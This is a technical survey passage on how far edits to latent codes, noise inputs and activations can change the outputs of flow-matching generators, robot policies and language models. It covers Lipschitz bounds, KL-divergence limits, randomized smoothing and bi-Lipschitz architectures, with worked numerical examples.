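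These models therefore have a global bound in both directions whenever L is finite. *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026) notes that this is the smallest bound that holds for every velocity with this L, since v = Lx reaches it, but that it may be far too high for a particular model. *MintFlow* (2026) derives a limit of e^(L·r) for an edit made partway through generation, where r is the remaining time. With L = 10, an edit to the initial code can grow up to 22,000-fold, and an edit halfway through can grow up to 148-fold.

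As with transformer blocks, the bound does not depend on whether points move apart or closer together. With v = −5x, distances shrink to 0.7% of their original size, but L is 5, so the bound allows them to grow 148-fold. *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026) avoids this with a one-sided constant, which measures only how fast points move apart and is negative when they move closer. For one common version of flow matching, the paper distinguishes an early phase, in which part of the velocity may push points apart, from a later phase, in which that part pulls them together.

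#### Gaps in the data force large stretching

According to *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026), L may in practice grow without limit toward the end of generation, although earlier theory assumes that it stays bounded. *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the velocity can be especially sensitive when the data form well-separated clusters and little noise remains.

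A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose half the data lie near −1 and half near 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and codes come from a standard normal distribution. An exact generator must send negative codes to the left cluster and positive codes to the right one, so it has to stretch the codes around zero across the gap. Its slope at z = 0 is the density of the codes divided by the density of the data, or about 54,000. Moving a code from −0.0005 to 0.0005 moves the output by 0.66. At z = 1, the slope is only 0.27, so a small edit shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Better training would not remove the steep part, because any accurate generator of this kind must have it.

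*Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) extends this argument to images. In any invertible generator, the product of the Jacobian's singular values equals the density of the code divided by the density of the image. If an image is in a region where the model rarely generates anything, the generator must greatly stretch small changes to the code in at least some directions. The paper proves that the probability that the average stretching exceeds any fixed factor approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

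This theorem makes the strong assumptions that the model generates only images close to a fixed number of training images, and that the real images to be reconstructed can have any possible pixel values, including ones that look like noise. The theorem therefore concerns real images that the model represents poorly. Typical random codes produce images in dense regions, where the same formula gives much less stretching.

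The experiments in the same paper come closer to latent editing. They run the generator backwards on each of 100 photographs to obtain a code, add a small perturbation to the code, and generate the image again. In two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and in FLUX, codes whose images changed more under the perturbation also tended to have larger reconstruction errors.

Higher image quality may come with greater sensitivity. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) compares three generators trained on the same images and finds that the ones that produce better images have Jacobians with larger eigenvalues, mainly in the early and middle steps of generation. Each Jacobian covers one step, so this doesn't show how much an edit grows by the end of generation. In a small experiment, *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) measured the sensitivity of a whole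 flow and found values above 4 in some places. Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant during training kept the sensitivity low everywhere.

#### Inversion error is not sensitivity

Reconstruction errors in these generators also arise because a computer approximates the continuous motion with discrete steps, and reversing a step requires the velocity at its unknown starting point. As *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* (2026) explains, the simplest method uses the velocity at the known end of the step instead, which is exact only in special cases, such as when the velocity stays constant. These errors accumulate from step to step, and *Adams Bashforth Moulton Solver for Inversion and Editing in Rectified Flow* (2025) tries to reduce the accumulated error with a more accurate solver.

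More steps reduce this error but not the sensitivity. With v = 2x and ten steps, going backwards and then forwards returns 66% of the starting value. With 100 steps, it returns 96%. The generator stretches edits by a factor of 6.2 with ten steps and 7.2 with 100. In tests with FLUX, *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* reports that the reconstruction error, on a scale of perceived difference, fell from 0.125 with 8 steps to 0.050 with 16 and 0.020 with 32. An error this low shows that the solver is accurate, but it doesn't limit how much an edit to the code can change the output.

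*Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) directly edited the starting codes of a flow-matching generator with 3,072 dimensions. The edits had length 0.55, while a typical code has length about 55. Some edits had random directions, and others followed the directions that the generator's Jacobian stretches most. Edits along the most stretched directions changed the image into another plausible image instead of adding pixel noise. The most sensitive directions may therefore be the ones people most want to edit along, and a bound based on random edits would underestimate their effect.

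## Bounds on probabilities, latent refinement and added noise

If a tiny edit can turn one image into another, no useful guarantee covers every image. But someone who generates thousands of images may care more about how often something appears, such as a face with glasses or a broken picture. One guarantee about this frequency holds for every generator and needs no Lipschitz constant.

### The same shift for every code

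Let P be the distribution of random codes and Q the distribution of edited codes. If the same generator G turns both into images, the data-processing inequality, which Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, apply to image generators, gives

KL(images from Q ‖ images from P) ≤ KL(Q ‖ P).

The generator may map different codes to the same image, which makes the two distributions harder to tell apart, but it can't add information about which distribution a code came from. If G is invertible, the inequality also holds for G⁻¹, so the two sides are equal. The same is true of total variation. The probability that the image shows glasses is the probability of the set of codes that G maps to images with glasses.

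Suppose the codes have a standard normal distribution and every code receives the same shift Δ. The KL divergence is then ½‖Δ‖². Only the coordinate along Δ matters, and in this coordinate the edit moves a bell curve with standard deviation 1 by a distance of ‖Δ‖. The old and new curves cross halfway between their centers. The event whose probability changes most is that a code lies beyond the crossing point. With Φ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, this event has probability 1 − Φ(‖Δ‖/2) before the shift and Φ(‖Δ‖/2) after it. No event's probability can therefore change by more than

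2Φ(‖Δ‖/2) − 1.

If an event has probability p before the shift, its probability afterward is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖Δ‖), which is a sharper limit.

| Length of shift | KL (nats) | Largest change in any probability | Highest new probability of a 1% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 8 points | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 38 points | 9.2% |
| 4 | 8 | 95 points | 95% |

These formulas don't depend on the number of dimensions. A code with 3,072 entries typically has a length of about 55, so a shift of length 1 changes it by less than 2%, but may still change a probability by 38 percentage points. However, neither a deeper generator nor exploding inverses weaken the limit. If 0.1% of random codes produce a broken image, a shift of length 1 can raise this share to at most 1.8%.

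Individual outputs can still move any distance. In the earlier example of a generator with two clusters, a shift of 0.001 moved one output by 0.66. The same shift changes the share of outputs in either cluster by at most 0.04 percentage points, because very few codes lie that close to the boundary. The guarantee helps someone who draws a new random code each time, but not someone who has chosen one image and wants to edit its code.

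### Shifts that depend on the code

Refinement methods usually compute a different shift for each code. Eyring and colleagues train a network f that replaces a random code x with x + f(x), so that an unchanged image generator produces images that score higher on reward models. To find the KL divergence between the new and old codes, they compare the two log densities at x + f(x). The difference is

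x·f(x) + ½‖f(x)‖² − ln|det(I + J)|,

where J is the Jacobian of f at x. For normally distributed x, the average of x·f(x) equals the average of the trace of J, a result known as Stein's lemma. Therefore

KL = E[½‖f(x)‖² + Tr J − ln|det(I + J)|].

The terms with J measure how much the edit squeezes codes together or spreads them out. If every code receives the same shift, J is zero and only ½‖Δ‖² remains.

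Two extreme cases show that average displacement is a poor measure of how much the distribution of codes changes. The edit f(x) = −x sends every code to zero, so the generator produces the same image every time. In d dimensions, the mean squared displacement is d, but the KL divergence is infinite. The edit f(x) = −2x moves every code twice as far, from x to −x. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the distribution of codes stays the same and the KL divergence is zero, even though each code may now give a different image.

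Even a very small displacement can make the divergence infinite. Rounding one entry of the code to the nearest multiple of 0.1 moves it by about 0.03, but the probability that the entry is a multiple of 0.1 goes from 0 to 1. Whether anyone would notice the difference depends on how much the generator stretches distances, which its Lipschitz constant bounds.

Eyring and colleagues drop the two terms with J and use only ½‖f(x)‖² as a penalty in training. They prove that if f has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, the dropped terms add up to at most

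d(−ln(1 − L) − L),

which is about dL²/2 for small L. The condition excludes f(x) = −x, whose constant is exactly 1. They call the error negligible when L is small, but the factor d can make it large. Take f(x) = −0.1x with 3,072 dimensions. The term they keep is 15.4 nats and the terms they drop are 16.5 nats, so the approximation gives less than half of the true divergence. Training starts from f = 0, where the approximation is exact, but the loss penalizes only the length of the edit and doesn't keep L small.

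The method still works well in practice. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the objects, counts, colors and positions in a prompt, it raised the score of the generator SANA-Sprint from 0.70 to 0.75. Training the generator itself on the same reward lowered the score to 0.67. Leaving the generator unchanged and penalizing long edits may both have helped, but this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

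Generating N images and keeping the one with the highest reward scored even better, at 0.79, but took 15 seconds per image instead of 0.3. This method also guarantees that nothing becomes more than N times as likely as it is in a single generated image, because the chosen image can show something only if at least one of the N images shows it.

### What limits latent refinement

The latent refinement method of Peng and Gao, called Latent-space Flow Refinement, uses no reward. It trains a refiner in four steps:

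1. Run the generator backwards on a real image to obtain its code z₁.
2. Mix a little random noise into z₁, to make the refiner less sensitive to errors in the backward run.
3. Draw an unrelated random code z and a time t between 0 and 1, and compute the mixture (1 − t)z + tz₁.
4. Train the network to predict the direction z₁ − z from the mixture and t.

To refine a new random code, the method starts at t = 0 and follows the predicted direction until t = 1. The FID depends on the amount of noise in the second step. On MNIST, it was 2.02 without noise, 1.46 with a maximum noise weight of 0.1, and 2.65 with a maximum of 0.5. The method also lowered the FID from 4.84 to 3.10 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.47 to 8.75 on a face dataset.

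The loss doesn't penalize the length of the edit and the method doesn't cap it, but the target imposes an indirect limit. A perfect refiner would give its codes the same distribution as the codes of real images. If the generator is invertible, the KL divergence between refined and original outputs would then equal the divergence between real images and the generator's original outputs. The refiner would change probabilities only as much as needed to correct the generator's errors, but it could still freely swap which images individual codes produce, as the example with f(x) = −2x shows. An imperfect refiner doesn't have this limit, and a good FID doesn't establish one.

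It is also unclear why a single step works so well. At t = 0, the network receives only z, which is unrelated to z₁, so the prediction with the smallest average error is the mean of all z₁, minus z. One full step would then move every code to that mean, which is the complete collapse described above. A generator that always produced the same image couldn't reach an FID of 1.46, so either the trained network is far from this optimum or the program differs from the written algorithm.

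Peng and Gao also applied their refiner, without retraining it, to a less well-trained generator with an FID of 7.61. One step improved the FID to 6.86, but ten steps worsened it to 8.64, probably because the refinement overshot again. A limit on the KL divergence would have limited how much the probabilities could change, but it wouldn't have prevented this overshoot.

Some methods called latent refinement are meant to change probabilities a lot. *Latent Refinement via Flow Matching for Training-free Linear Inverse Problem Solving* (Askari, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs images from blurred or incomplete measurements. While a flow-matching model generates the latent code, the method adds a correction toward codes that agree with the measurement. A clear measurement should exclude almost every image the generator could produce without it, so a small KL divergence between the corrected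 and original distributions would be a sign of failure.

### Robot policies steered through their noise

Some robots use the same kind of generator to produce their movements. The policy, the network that controls the robot, turns an observation and a random noise vector into a short sequence of actions. An earlier method, DSRL, leaves the policy unchanged and trains a second network to choose the noise vector.

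The chosen vectors can easily differ from those the policy saw in training. *LoRN* (2026) points out that the length of a random vector with N entries varies by about 1/√(2N) of its average, which is 13% for a small policy with 28 noise entries and 0.1% for a large model with 506,880. Making every noise vector 1% longer therefore produces a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats in the small policy, but 50 nats in the large one. The formula for a fixed shift doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the formula for edits that depend on the noise does.

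#### A limit on average displacement

*Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (Simsir and Oguz, 2026) keeps the random noise ε and adds a learned correction Δ to it. The correction depends on ε and on the current state of the robot and its surroundings. Training maximizes an estimate of future reward while keeping the mean squared length of Δ below a limit, which was 0.35 in most experiments. The penalty on length increases when the mean is above the limit and decreases when it is below. On a real robot arm, the method raised successful pick-and-place trials from 18 to 33 out of 40 and successful mug-hanging trials from 11 to 17 out of 20.

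Simsir and Oguz call the limit a trust region and base it on Eyring and colleagues' approximation, under which the KL divergence is half the mean squared length. The approximation would be exact if Δ didn't depend on ε. In a state where the squared length is 0.35, the divergence would then be 0.175 nats, and no event's probability could change by more than 23 percentage points. The limit applies to the average over states, so the shift could still be much larger in a few of them.

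When Δ depends on ε, the limit guarantees much less. Suppose the robot passes an obstacle on the left if the first noise entry is negative and on the right if it is positive, so each happens half the time. A constant shift with a squared length of 0.35 can raise the share of passes on the right to 72%. A correction with the same mean squared length can raise it to 97% by changing the first entry only when it is between −1.9 and 0, and moving it to just above zero. If the correction moves all of these values to exactly the same point, the KL divergence is infinite.

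The limit rules out complete collapse, because sending all noise to one point requires a mean squared displacement of at least d. Collapsing even a single entry requires at least 1.

Simsir and Oguz write that the approximation applies "in the small-Jacobian regime", but they constrain only the length of Δ, not its Jacobian. They check for collapse by estimating how varied the resulting actions are. In one simulated task, their method produced more varied actions than DSRL but less varied actions than the unsteered policy. When they removed the adaptive penalty, variety declined steadily, and they suspect that the correction was sending most noise vectors close to a single point. For a policy with 28 noise entries, it would take little compute to calculate the missing terms with J and penalize them too.

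Changes also add up because the policy draws new noise for each decision. In a small test with four equally good goals, the steered policy still reached several of them at limits of 0.01 and 0.05, but at a limit of 0.1 it settled on one. It could settle on one goal even if the approximation were exact. If the policy draws noise at each of the 20 steps, the three limits allow a total divergence of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 nat. One goal's share could then rise from an equal 25% to 46%, 73% and 91%, respectively.

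#### Does a fixed generator constrain behavior?

In *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026) train a one-step generator only to imitate demonstrations, and a second network to choose the noise vector with the highest expected reward. They argue that the generator's structure keeps the behavior close to the demonstrations, so no penalty needs tuning. Without further restrictions, the second network chose longer and longer noise vectors, so they rescale each vector to length √d, the typical length of random noise in d dimensions, and also train the generator on vectors of this length. Their method had the highest success rate in each of four real-robot tasks, with 20 trials per task.

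This rule ensures that the generator never receives a vector of unfamiliar length, but it doesn't make the resulting action probable. Random vectors of length √d are equally likely to point in any direction, so none is more typical than another. If one in a million of them causes a dangerous movement in some state, the second network can output it every time the robot is in that state. The network always outputs the same vector for the same state, so the KL divergence from random noise is infinite. Choosing the best of N random vectors would at least ensure that no action becomes more than N times as likely in any one decision.

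Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, go further and use one constant noise vector in every state. Vectors found by search improved performance on 46 of 51 tasks, so an infinite KL divergence isn't necessarily harmful, but it does remove any guarantee about probabilities. They also tried 300 constant vectors in an obstacle course, and a few led the robot along a route that didn't appear in the demonstrations. They note that nearby noise vectors can produce very different actions.

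Keeping outputs within a generator's range may not exclude much either. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that for almost all parameter values, many common networks can produce any output given the right input, so for these networks the restriction excludes nothing. Examples include transformers, diffusion models with deterministic solvers and certain robot policies. The proof allows inputs of any length, so it doesn't apply directly to Im and colleagues' restricted vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that an input that produces a harmful output may be very hard to find, even though one exists.

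### Adding noise to a language model

A language model's activations are deterministic once the preceding text is fixed. An edit moves an activation from one point to another, and the KL divergence between distributions concentrated at two different points is infinite. The data-processing inequality therefore gives no useful bound on how much the edit changes the model's output.

Adding Gaussian noise to the activation solves this problem. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analyzed this approach for image classifiers. They add independent noise with standard deviation σ to each entry of the input. If the classifier then gives a certain answer with probability p, it gives the same answer after an edit δ with probability at least

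Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is the earlier formula for a fixed shift, with length measured in units of σ. Cohen and colleagues show that the limit cannot be improved without knowing more about the classifier. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the edit separates the inputs that get this answer from all others, and the probability falls exactly to the limit.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the classifier, which may be random. For a language model, the "classifier" can therefore consist of all later layers, the sampling of every later token, and a final judgment about whether the reply is a refusal. If the noisy model refuses a prompt with probability 99%, an edit of length σ cannot lower this below about 91%, and an edit of length 0.2σ cannot lower it below about 98.3%.

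#### The cost of the noise

The guarantee compares the noisy model with and without the edit, so it is of little use if the noise makes the model too inaccurate. Cohen and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. They took the model's most common answer over many noisy copies of each image. With σ = 0.25, this answer was correct for 67% of images, and for 49% it provably stayed correct under any edit of length up to 0.5. To cover edits of length up to 3, they increased σ to 1. Accuracy then fell to 44%, and only 12% of images had a correct answer that was guaranteed not to change under such edits.

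The limit on how much a probability can change requires no sampling, but proving that the most common answer stays the same takes extra computation, because that answer's probability has to be estimated from noisy runs. If 100 noisy runs all give the same answer, then with 99.9% confidence no edit shorter than 1.5σ changes the most common answer. With 100,000 identical answers, this length increases only to 3.8σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which extends the method to models that answer questions about images, describes the usual tens to hundreds of thousands of runs per input as impractical for large models. It therefore studies how the guarantee depends on the number of samples.

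Activations have many dimensions, which makes the noise very large compared with the edit. In GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions, the noise is about 40σ long. To keep every probability from changing by more than 38 percentage points, σ must be at least as large as the steering vector's length. If this vector is a tenth as long as the activation, the noise must be four times as long as the activation, or 20 times as long to keep the changes within 8 points. An ordinary model is unlikely to work well with so much noise, although training with noise might help.

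*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to a model's embedding vectors, the activations before the first layer. To defend against harmful prompts, it runs the model on several noisy copies of the embeddings and combines the predicted tokens. In one variant, the noise changes only the length of each vector, because the direction may carry most of the meaning. This may preserve text quality, but the smoothing theorem no longer covers edits in other directions, because noise along one line can't mask an edit perpendicular to it.

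#### Noise along a single steering vector

If the guarantee has to cover only one steering vector, it is enough to add noise along that vector's direction, which amounts to choosing the steering strength at random. Suppose the strength has a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and steering raises its mean from 0 to γ. Then no behavior's probability can change by more than 2Φ(γ/(2τ)) − 1, or about 38 percentage points if γ = τ. Because the noise lies along a single line, this bound no longer depends on the number of dimensions in the representation.

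If the model draws the strength once and uses it at every position, this limit covers a whole reply of any length. For a given prompt, the reply depends only on this one number and the usual randomness of sampling, so the limit doesn't grow with each token. If the model drew a new strength for each of 1,000 tokens, the combined shift would be about 32 times as large relative to the noise, and the limit would be too weak to rule anything out. Even with a single draw, the guarantee only limits how much two models with random steering strengths differ from each other, not how much either differs from the unsteered model.

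## Models built to satisfy a bound, and what it costs

Ordinary training doesn't limit how strongly a network responds to an edit, so a bound computed afterward depends on whatever weights training produced. Some researchers instead build a limit into the architecture and enforce it at every training step. For a simple change of coordinates, this can give a bound close to the stretching they measure. For harder tasks, such as those of language models and image generators, a tight limit greatly reduces accuracy.

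### Transformers with capped weights

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, built transformers entirely from parts with finite Lipschitz constants. They removed layer normalization. Because attention has no constant for activations of unlimited size, they capped the size of the token vectors at the input and calculated how much each block could add. They also changed the residual connections. With N blocks in total, each block replaces the activation x with

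(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x).

If each block has a constant of 1, so does this average, and the product over all N blocks stays at 1. With ordinary residual connections, the product could be as large as 2^N.

The weight matrices also need a cap. Newhouse and colleagues used an optimizer called Muon, whose steps have norm at most the learning rate η. Weight decay, which shrinks the matrix by a factor of 1 − λη at every step, then gives a strict limit. After one step the norm is at most (1 − λη)‖W‖ + η, which is smaller than ‖W‖ whenever ‖W‖ exceeds 1/λ. AdamW, a more common optimizer, has no such limit on its steps. Two other methods worked better. Spectral normalization rescales the whole matrix to meet the cap, while a "soft cap" mainly lowers the largest singular values. In the largest models, a fast approximation let norms exceed the cap by around 10% under spectral normalization,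 so a certificate has to use the measured norms rather than the cap.

The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text. LipsFormer is an earlier design that doesn't cap the weights during training.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
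| Weight cap 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight cap 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight cap 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

The model with a bound of 10 had a loss of 5.05 nats per token, compared with 3.28 for the baseline. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among 156 and 27 equally likely tokens, respectively. Matching the baseline took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text.

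A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify any edit in practice, because it guarantees an output change of at most 1 only for edits no larger than 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. A 64-bit number can be as small as 10⁻²⁶⁴, but adding it to an activation entry of ordinary size would leave the entry unchanged, because the format keeps only about 16 digits.

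Most of the exponent comes from activations that the model never produces. With a cap of 16 on every matrix, the paper's rules allow the 24 blocks to enlarge an activation about 10²⁰-fold, and the bound for attention grows with the square of the activation's size. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry was 160. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. Small activations don't prove low sensitivity, however, since a function can stay between −1 and 1 and still change abruptly. By a rough calculation with the same rules, a proof that activations never exceed 160 would still leave a bound of around 10¹⁰⁰.

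A bound of 10 also becomes looser when converted to Euclidean length. Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector's size by the root mean square of its entries, at the token position where this is largest, and there are far more logits than activation entries. With the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 (768 entries and about 50,000 tokens), a constant of 10 in this measure corresponds to about 81 in Euclidean length. Activations in this model can't be longer than about 28. For an edit of 1% of that length, the limit on the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities is 125 nats, which is too large to be useful. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.001 nats, the edit can be no longer than 0.0008, or 0.003% of the maximum activation length.

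Enforcing a small bound reduces performance less on easier tasks. Newhouse and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a larger unconstrained model, though they caution that the larger model may not have been tuned carefully. They also trained two small image classifiers, with bounds of 15 and 7,619. Both reached about 45% accuracy, but it took larger perturbations to fool the one with the smaller bound.

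### Limits in both directions

Capping each block can also keep an invertible generator from stretching edits without limit. In a residual flow, each block computes F(x) = x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1. The block can't bring two points much closer together, because g can cancel only part of the distance between them:

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖x − y‖.

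The inverse of one block therefore stretches distances by at most 1/(1 − L). For m blocks, *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (Vérine, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) gives a limit of (1 + L)^m from image to code and 1/(1 − L)^m from code to image. The second limit is the relevant one for edits to the code.

With L = 0.9 and ten blocks, the first limit is 613 and the second is 10¹⁰. The second limit is finite, unlike the worst case for affine coupling blocks, but no more useful. The formula can't be improved without knowing more about g, because g(x) = −Lx reaches the limit exactly. To keep the stretching below 10, L has to be at most 0.21 for ten blocks and 0.023 for 100.

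A small L also makes the inverse faster to compute. The computer finds x by repeating x ← y − g(x), and each repetition multiplies the remaining error by at most L. Gaining one decimal digit of accuracy can take 22 repetitions at L = 0.9, but fewer than two at L = 0.2.

### An adapter with a distortion budget

One can choose the total bound first and divide it among the blocks, instead of choosing L for each block and accepting the product. Nützel, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) did this for medical images in *Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters*. Their generator produces latent codes for a pretrained autoencoder, whose decoder turns the codes into images. They left the autoencoder unchanged and inserted an invertible adapter between its codes and the generator. They trained the adapter so that two adapted codes are similar when their images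 are similar according to a medical image model, which should make the codes easier for a generator to learn. The adapter's inverse then converts generated codes back to the form that the decoder takes as input.

Each block of the adapter computes

B(x) = cx + r(cx), with c = cosh λᵢ and Lip(r) ≤ tanh λᵢ.

By the argument for residual flows, the block multiplies distances by a factor between c(1 − tanh λᵢ) and c(1 + tanh λᵢ). These limits equal cosh λᵢ ∓ sinh λᵢ, or e^(−λᵢ) and e^(λᵢ), so c makes the limits for shrinking and stretching symmetric. Orthogonal matrices between the blocks leave distances unchanged, so the whole adapter multiplies distances by a factor between e^(−λ) and e^λ, where λ is the sum of all λᵢ. The program rescales the weights of each of r's layers to keep r within its limit, so the bound holds throughout training.

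Nützel and colleagues estimated the adapter's budget, λ, from the data. The adapter can change the ratio between two distances by a factor of at most e^(2λ), so they sampled groups of three images and calculated the smallest λ that would let it match the medical model's ratio for each group. A λ of 0.5 was large enough for 99.3% of the groups in a set of chest X-rays and 98.5% in a set of CT scans. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because one map has to serve all the groups at once. With λ = 0.5, the adapter can multiply distances by between 0.61 and 1.65.

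The adapter lowered the FID from 20.2 to 17.9 on X-rays and from 20.2 to 15.5 on CT scans. On X-rays, the standard deviation across three training runs also fell from 7.5 to 0.7. One method that retrains the autoencoder reached 15.1 on X-rays but gave no improvement on CT scans. Values of λ between 0.25 and 2 gave no clear trend, so there is little sign that the bound made the generator worse.

Removing the constraints did. The table gives the FID on X-rays for several kinds of invertible map, with one generator trained for each. The "controlled" versions limit the weights of the networks inside the map, but only the residual adapter has a certificate for the map as a whole.

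| Map | Unconstrained | Controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Additive coupling | 102.4 | 19.6 |
| Affine coupling | 58.8 | 17.1 |
| Spline coupling | 724.4 | 114.0 |
| Residual adapter | – | 18.3 |

Nützel and colleagues also measured the Jacobian at eight images. The unconstrained affine map stretched some directions 363-fold and an unconstrained residual map 1,474-fold, while both nearly flattened most other directions. The certified adapter stretched no direction by more than 6%. They conclude that invertibility alone is not enough. The table supports this, but the controlled spline map failed too, so controlling the weights isn't always enough either. They don't report an FID for the unconstrained residual map, which would have been the closest comparison.

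The bound of 1.65 is unusually tight for this field, at less than 1.6 times the largest stretching measured, but it covers only a small part of the system. It guarantees that a change of length ε in the adapted code changes the original code by at most 1.65ε. The certificate doesn't cover a fixed rescaling of the codes before they reach the generator, though the constant for that step would be easy to calculate. It also doesn't cover the decoder, so there is no guaranteed limit on how much the image changes.

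In one experiment, Nützel and colleagues edited X-rays to add a medical finding. With the adapter, the edit raised a classifier's probability for that finding by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.17 without it, and changed the other findings slightly more. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but they provide no evidence that a bounded adapter makes edits milder.

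### What a bounded generator can't produce

The adapter only had to rearrange codes slightly, but a generator has to turn normally distributed noise into data, which may form separate groups. The noise has no gaps, and a continuous map can't split it into separate pieces, so some codes must produce outputs between the groups.

Suppose two groups are a distance D apart and the generator stretches distances by at most K. The codes for one group must then lie at least D/K away from the codes for the other, and all codes in between produce outputs in the gap. If both groups are equally likely, the share of outputs in the gap is at least

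2Φ(D/(2K)) − 1.

This holds in any number of dimensions, because a flat strip through the center contains the fewest codes of any gap that separates two equally likely sets of normally distributed codes by a given distance. In the earlier example with clusters at −1 and 1, only about 0.1% of the data lie between −0.4 and 0.4. A generator with K = 1.65 would have to put at least 19% of its outputs there. For K = 10 the minimum is 3.2%, and for K = 100 it is 0.3%.

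Vérine and colleagues prove similar limits on how closely a flow can match its data in total variation. Their limit for two separate groups uses the probability that a code lies within D/K of the origin. If D is the whole gap between the groups, the radius should be D/(2K), since the midpoint is only D/2 from each group. The limit also becomes very weak in high dimensions, where almost no codes lie near the origin.

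They also show that a flow that can't compress codes enough will generate dense groups too rarely. Suppose half of the data lie within 0.01 of one point, and the map from data to codes stretches distances by at most 10. The codes for that half then lie within 0.1 of one point. At most 8% of one-dimensional codes, or 0.5% of two-dimensional ones, can lie that close to any one point, so the generator would produce this group far less than half the time.

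Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2020) prove a more general result in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*. If the data and the codes occupy regions with different numbers of separate pieces or holes, a sequence of maps can approach the data distribution only if their bi-Lipschitz constants grow without limit. In two-dimensional tests, a ten-layer residual flow visibly placed outputs outside the data's region, and a 100-layer one did better.

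One remedy is to draw an extra random number u and use it to choose among many invertible maps, so no single map has to separate the groups. With this change, a ten-layer flow outperformed the ordinary 100-layer flow. But the distribution of u depends on the code, so an edit can also change which map the generator uses, which makes a guarantee for edits more complicated.

Autoencoders can avoid very steep transitions between groups of images by producing blurred images in between. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces* (Kalinin, 2026) analyzes a case with two equally common groups, each represented by a single image, a or −a. The best decoder turns a one-dimensional code z into a · tanh(z/ℓ), which blends the two images in a strip around zero. The strip's width ℓ is roughly 1/(2 ln R), where R measures how much training penalizes blurring. Squaring R only halves the width,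 which doubles the decoder's slope.

### Choosing the bound after the accuracy

Schönlieb and Iske (2026) argue in *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* that these limits come from fixing one bound in advance. They prove that for any probability density and any positive error, some bi-Lipschitz map turns normally distributed noise into a distribution within that error of the density, in total variation. The map's constants may grow as the permitted error shrinks. This is compatible with the theorem of Cornish and colleagues, because each error has a finite constant even though no single constant works for all errors when the data have gaps.

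The proof uses a diffusion process that, by time t, has multiplied each data point by e^(−t/2) and added normal noise with variance 1 − e^(−t), so the data gradually turn into pure noise. If p_t is the density at time t, moving every point with velocity −½x − ½∇ln p_t(x) changes the distribution in the same way without randomness. The added noise smooths the gaps in the data. Starting from a small time δ instead of zero therefore keeps the velocity's slope finite for many kinds of data, and the resulting map is bi-Lipschitz. Schönlieb and Iske extend the result to all densities by first approximating them with smooth ones.

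Their formula for the slope also shows how much stretching an accurate generator may need. At δ = 0.01, the added noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. For data within a distance of 1 from the origin, the formula then limits the stretching during generation to about 4 × 10²⁰. Data with half the points at −1 and half at 1 reach this limit, which roughly squares when δ is halved. So the reply shows that bi-Lipschitz generators can be accurate, but an accurate one may need a constant too large to give a useful guarantee about an edit.

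Schönlieb and Iske also trained residual flows with 100 blocks on two-dimensional data. The table shows the total variation distance between the flow's outputs and the data, which is half the distance they report. The stretching limit, 1/(1 − L)^100, excludes the effect of learned rescaling layers between the blocks.

| L per block | Limit on stretching | Separate squares | Concentric rings | Two crescents |
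|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁴ | 30% | 36% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 10³⁰ | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 10¹³⁰ | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Diffusion model | not fixed | 8% | 3% | 6% |

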